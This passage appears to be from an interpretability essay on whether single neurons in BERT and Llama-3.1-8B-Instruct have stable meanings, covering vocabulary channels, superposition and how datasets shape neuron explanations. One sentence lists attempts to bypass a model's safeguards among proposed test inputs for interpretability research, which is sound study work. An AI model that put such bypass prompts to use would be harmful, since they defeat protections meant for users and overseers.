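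Those descriptions come from activating passages, and we can't tell from them whether one role unites the descriptions. But Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) also divide neurons without using passages. They compare a neuron's weights with the model's vocabulary and look for directions that pick out a few tokens very strongly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model with the "John" neuron, they split neurons into several such "vocabulary channels". This doesn't necessarily contradict the 1% figure, because one neuron's channels could be related. The number of meanings a neuron has depends partly on how finely a method divides them.

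### Does this answer the BERT result?

The BERT study examined whether the sentences that excite a neuron reveal a stable meaning, and the "John" neuron is further evidence that they may not. The newer work disputes only the inference that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis because their examples are unclear.

The units were also different. Neuron 221 is in BERT's last layer, so its contribution can't be traced through later layers. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from coordinates of a processing block's output had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons inside the block. They suspect the cause is the nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately.

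Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that there is much more need to compress information in the residual stream than in the neurons, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, coordinates of the residual stream could behave like random directions while the neurons inside the blocks do not.

The newer approach offers a partial remedy for those neurons. Neuron 2760 might look like a detector of password crackers in a collection of security manuals and like a detector of Gospels in a collection of sermons, which would be the same instability that neuron 221 showed. But the neuron's vector *w* is a fixed part of the model, so a researcher who read what it adds would find "John" in both cases.

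The dataset still affects when the neuron fires, with which sign, and which of its modes a researcher sees. testingthewaters therefore asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results are based on, in the November 2026 LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. The post proposes five kinds of text for further tests: new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, strings known to make models behave oddly, instructions that training specially emphasised, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

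These choices are reasonable because researchers study a model's internals partly to anticipate behaviour that ordinary text doesn't reveal. The post also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Researchers could test the BERT problem by having agents describe the same neurons from two very different corpora, then checking how well each description predicts the neurons' firings and effects in the other corpus.
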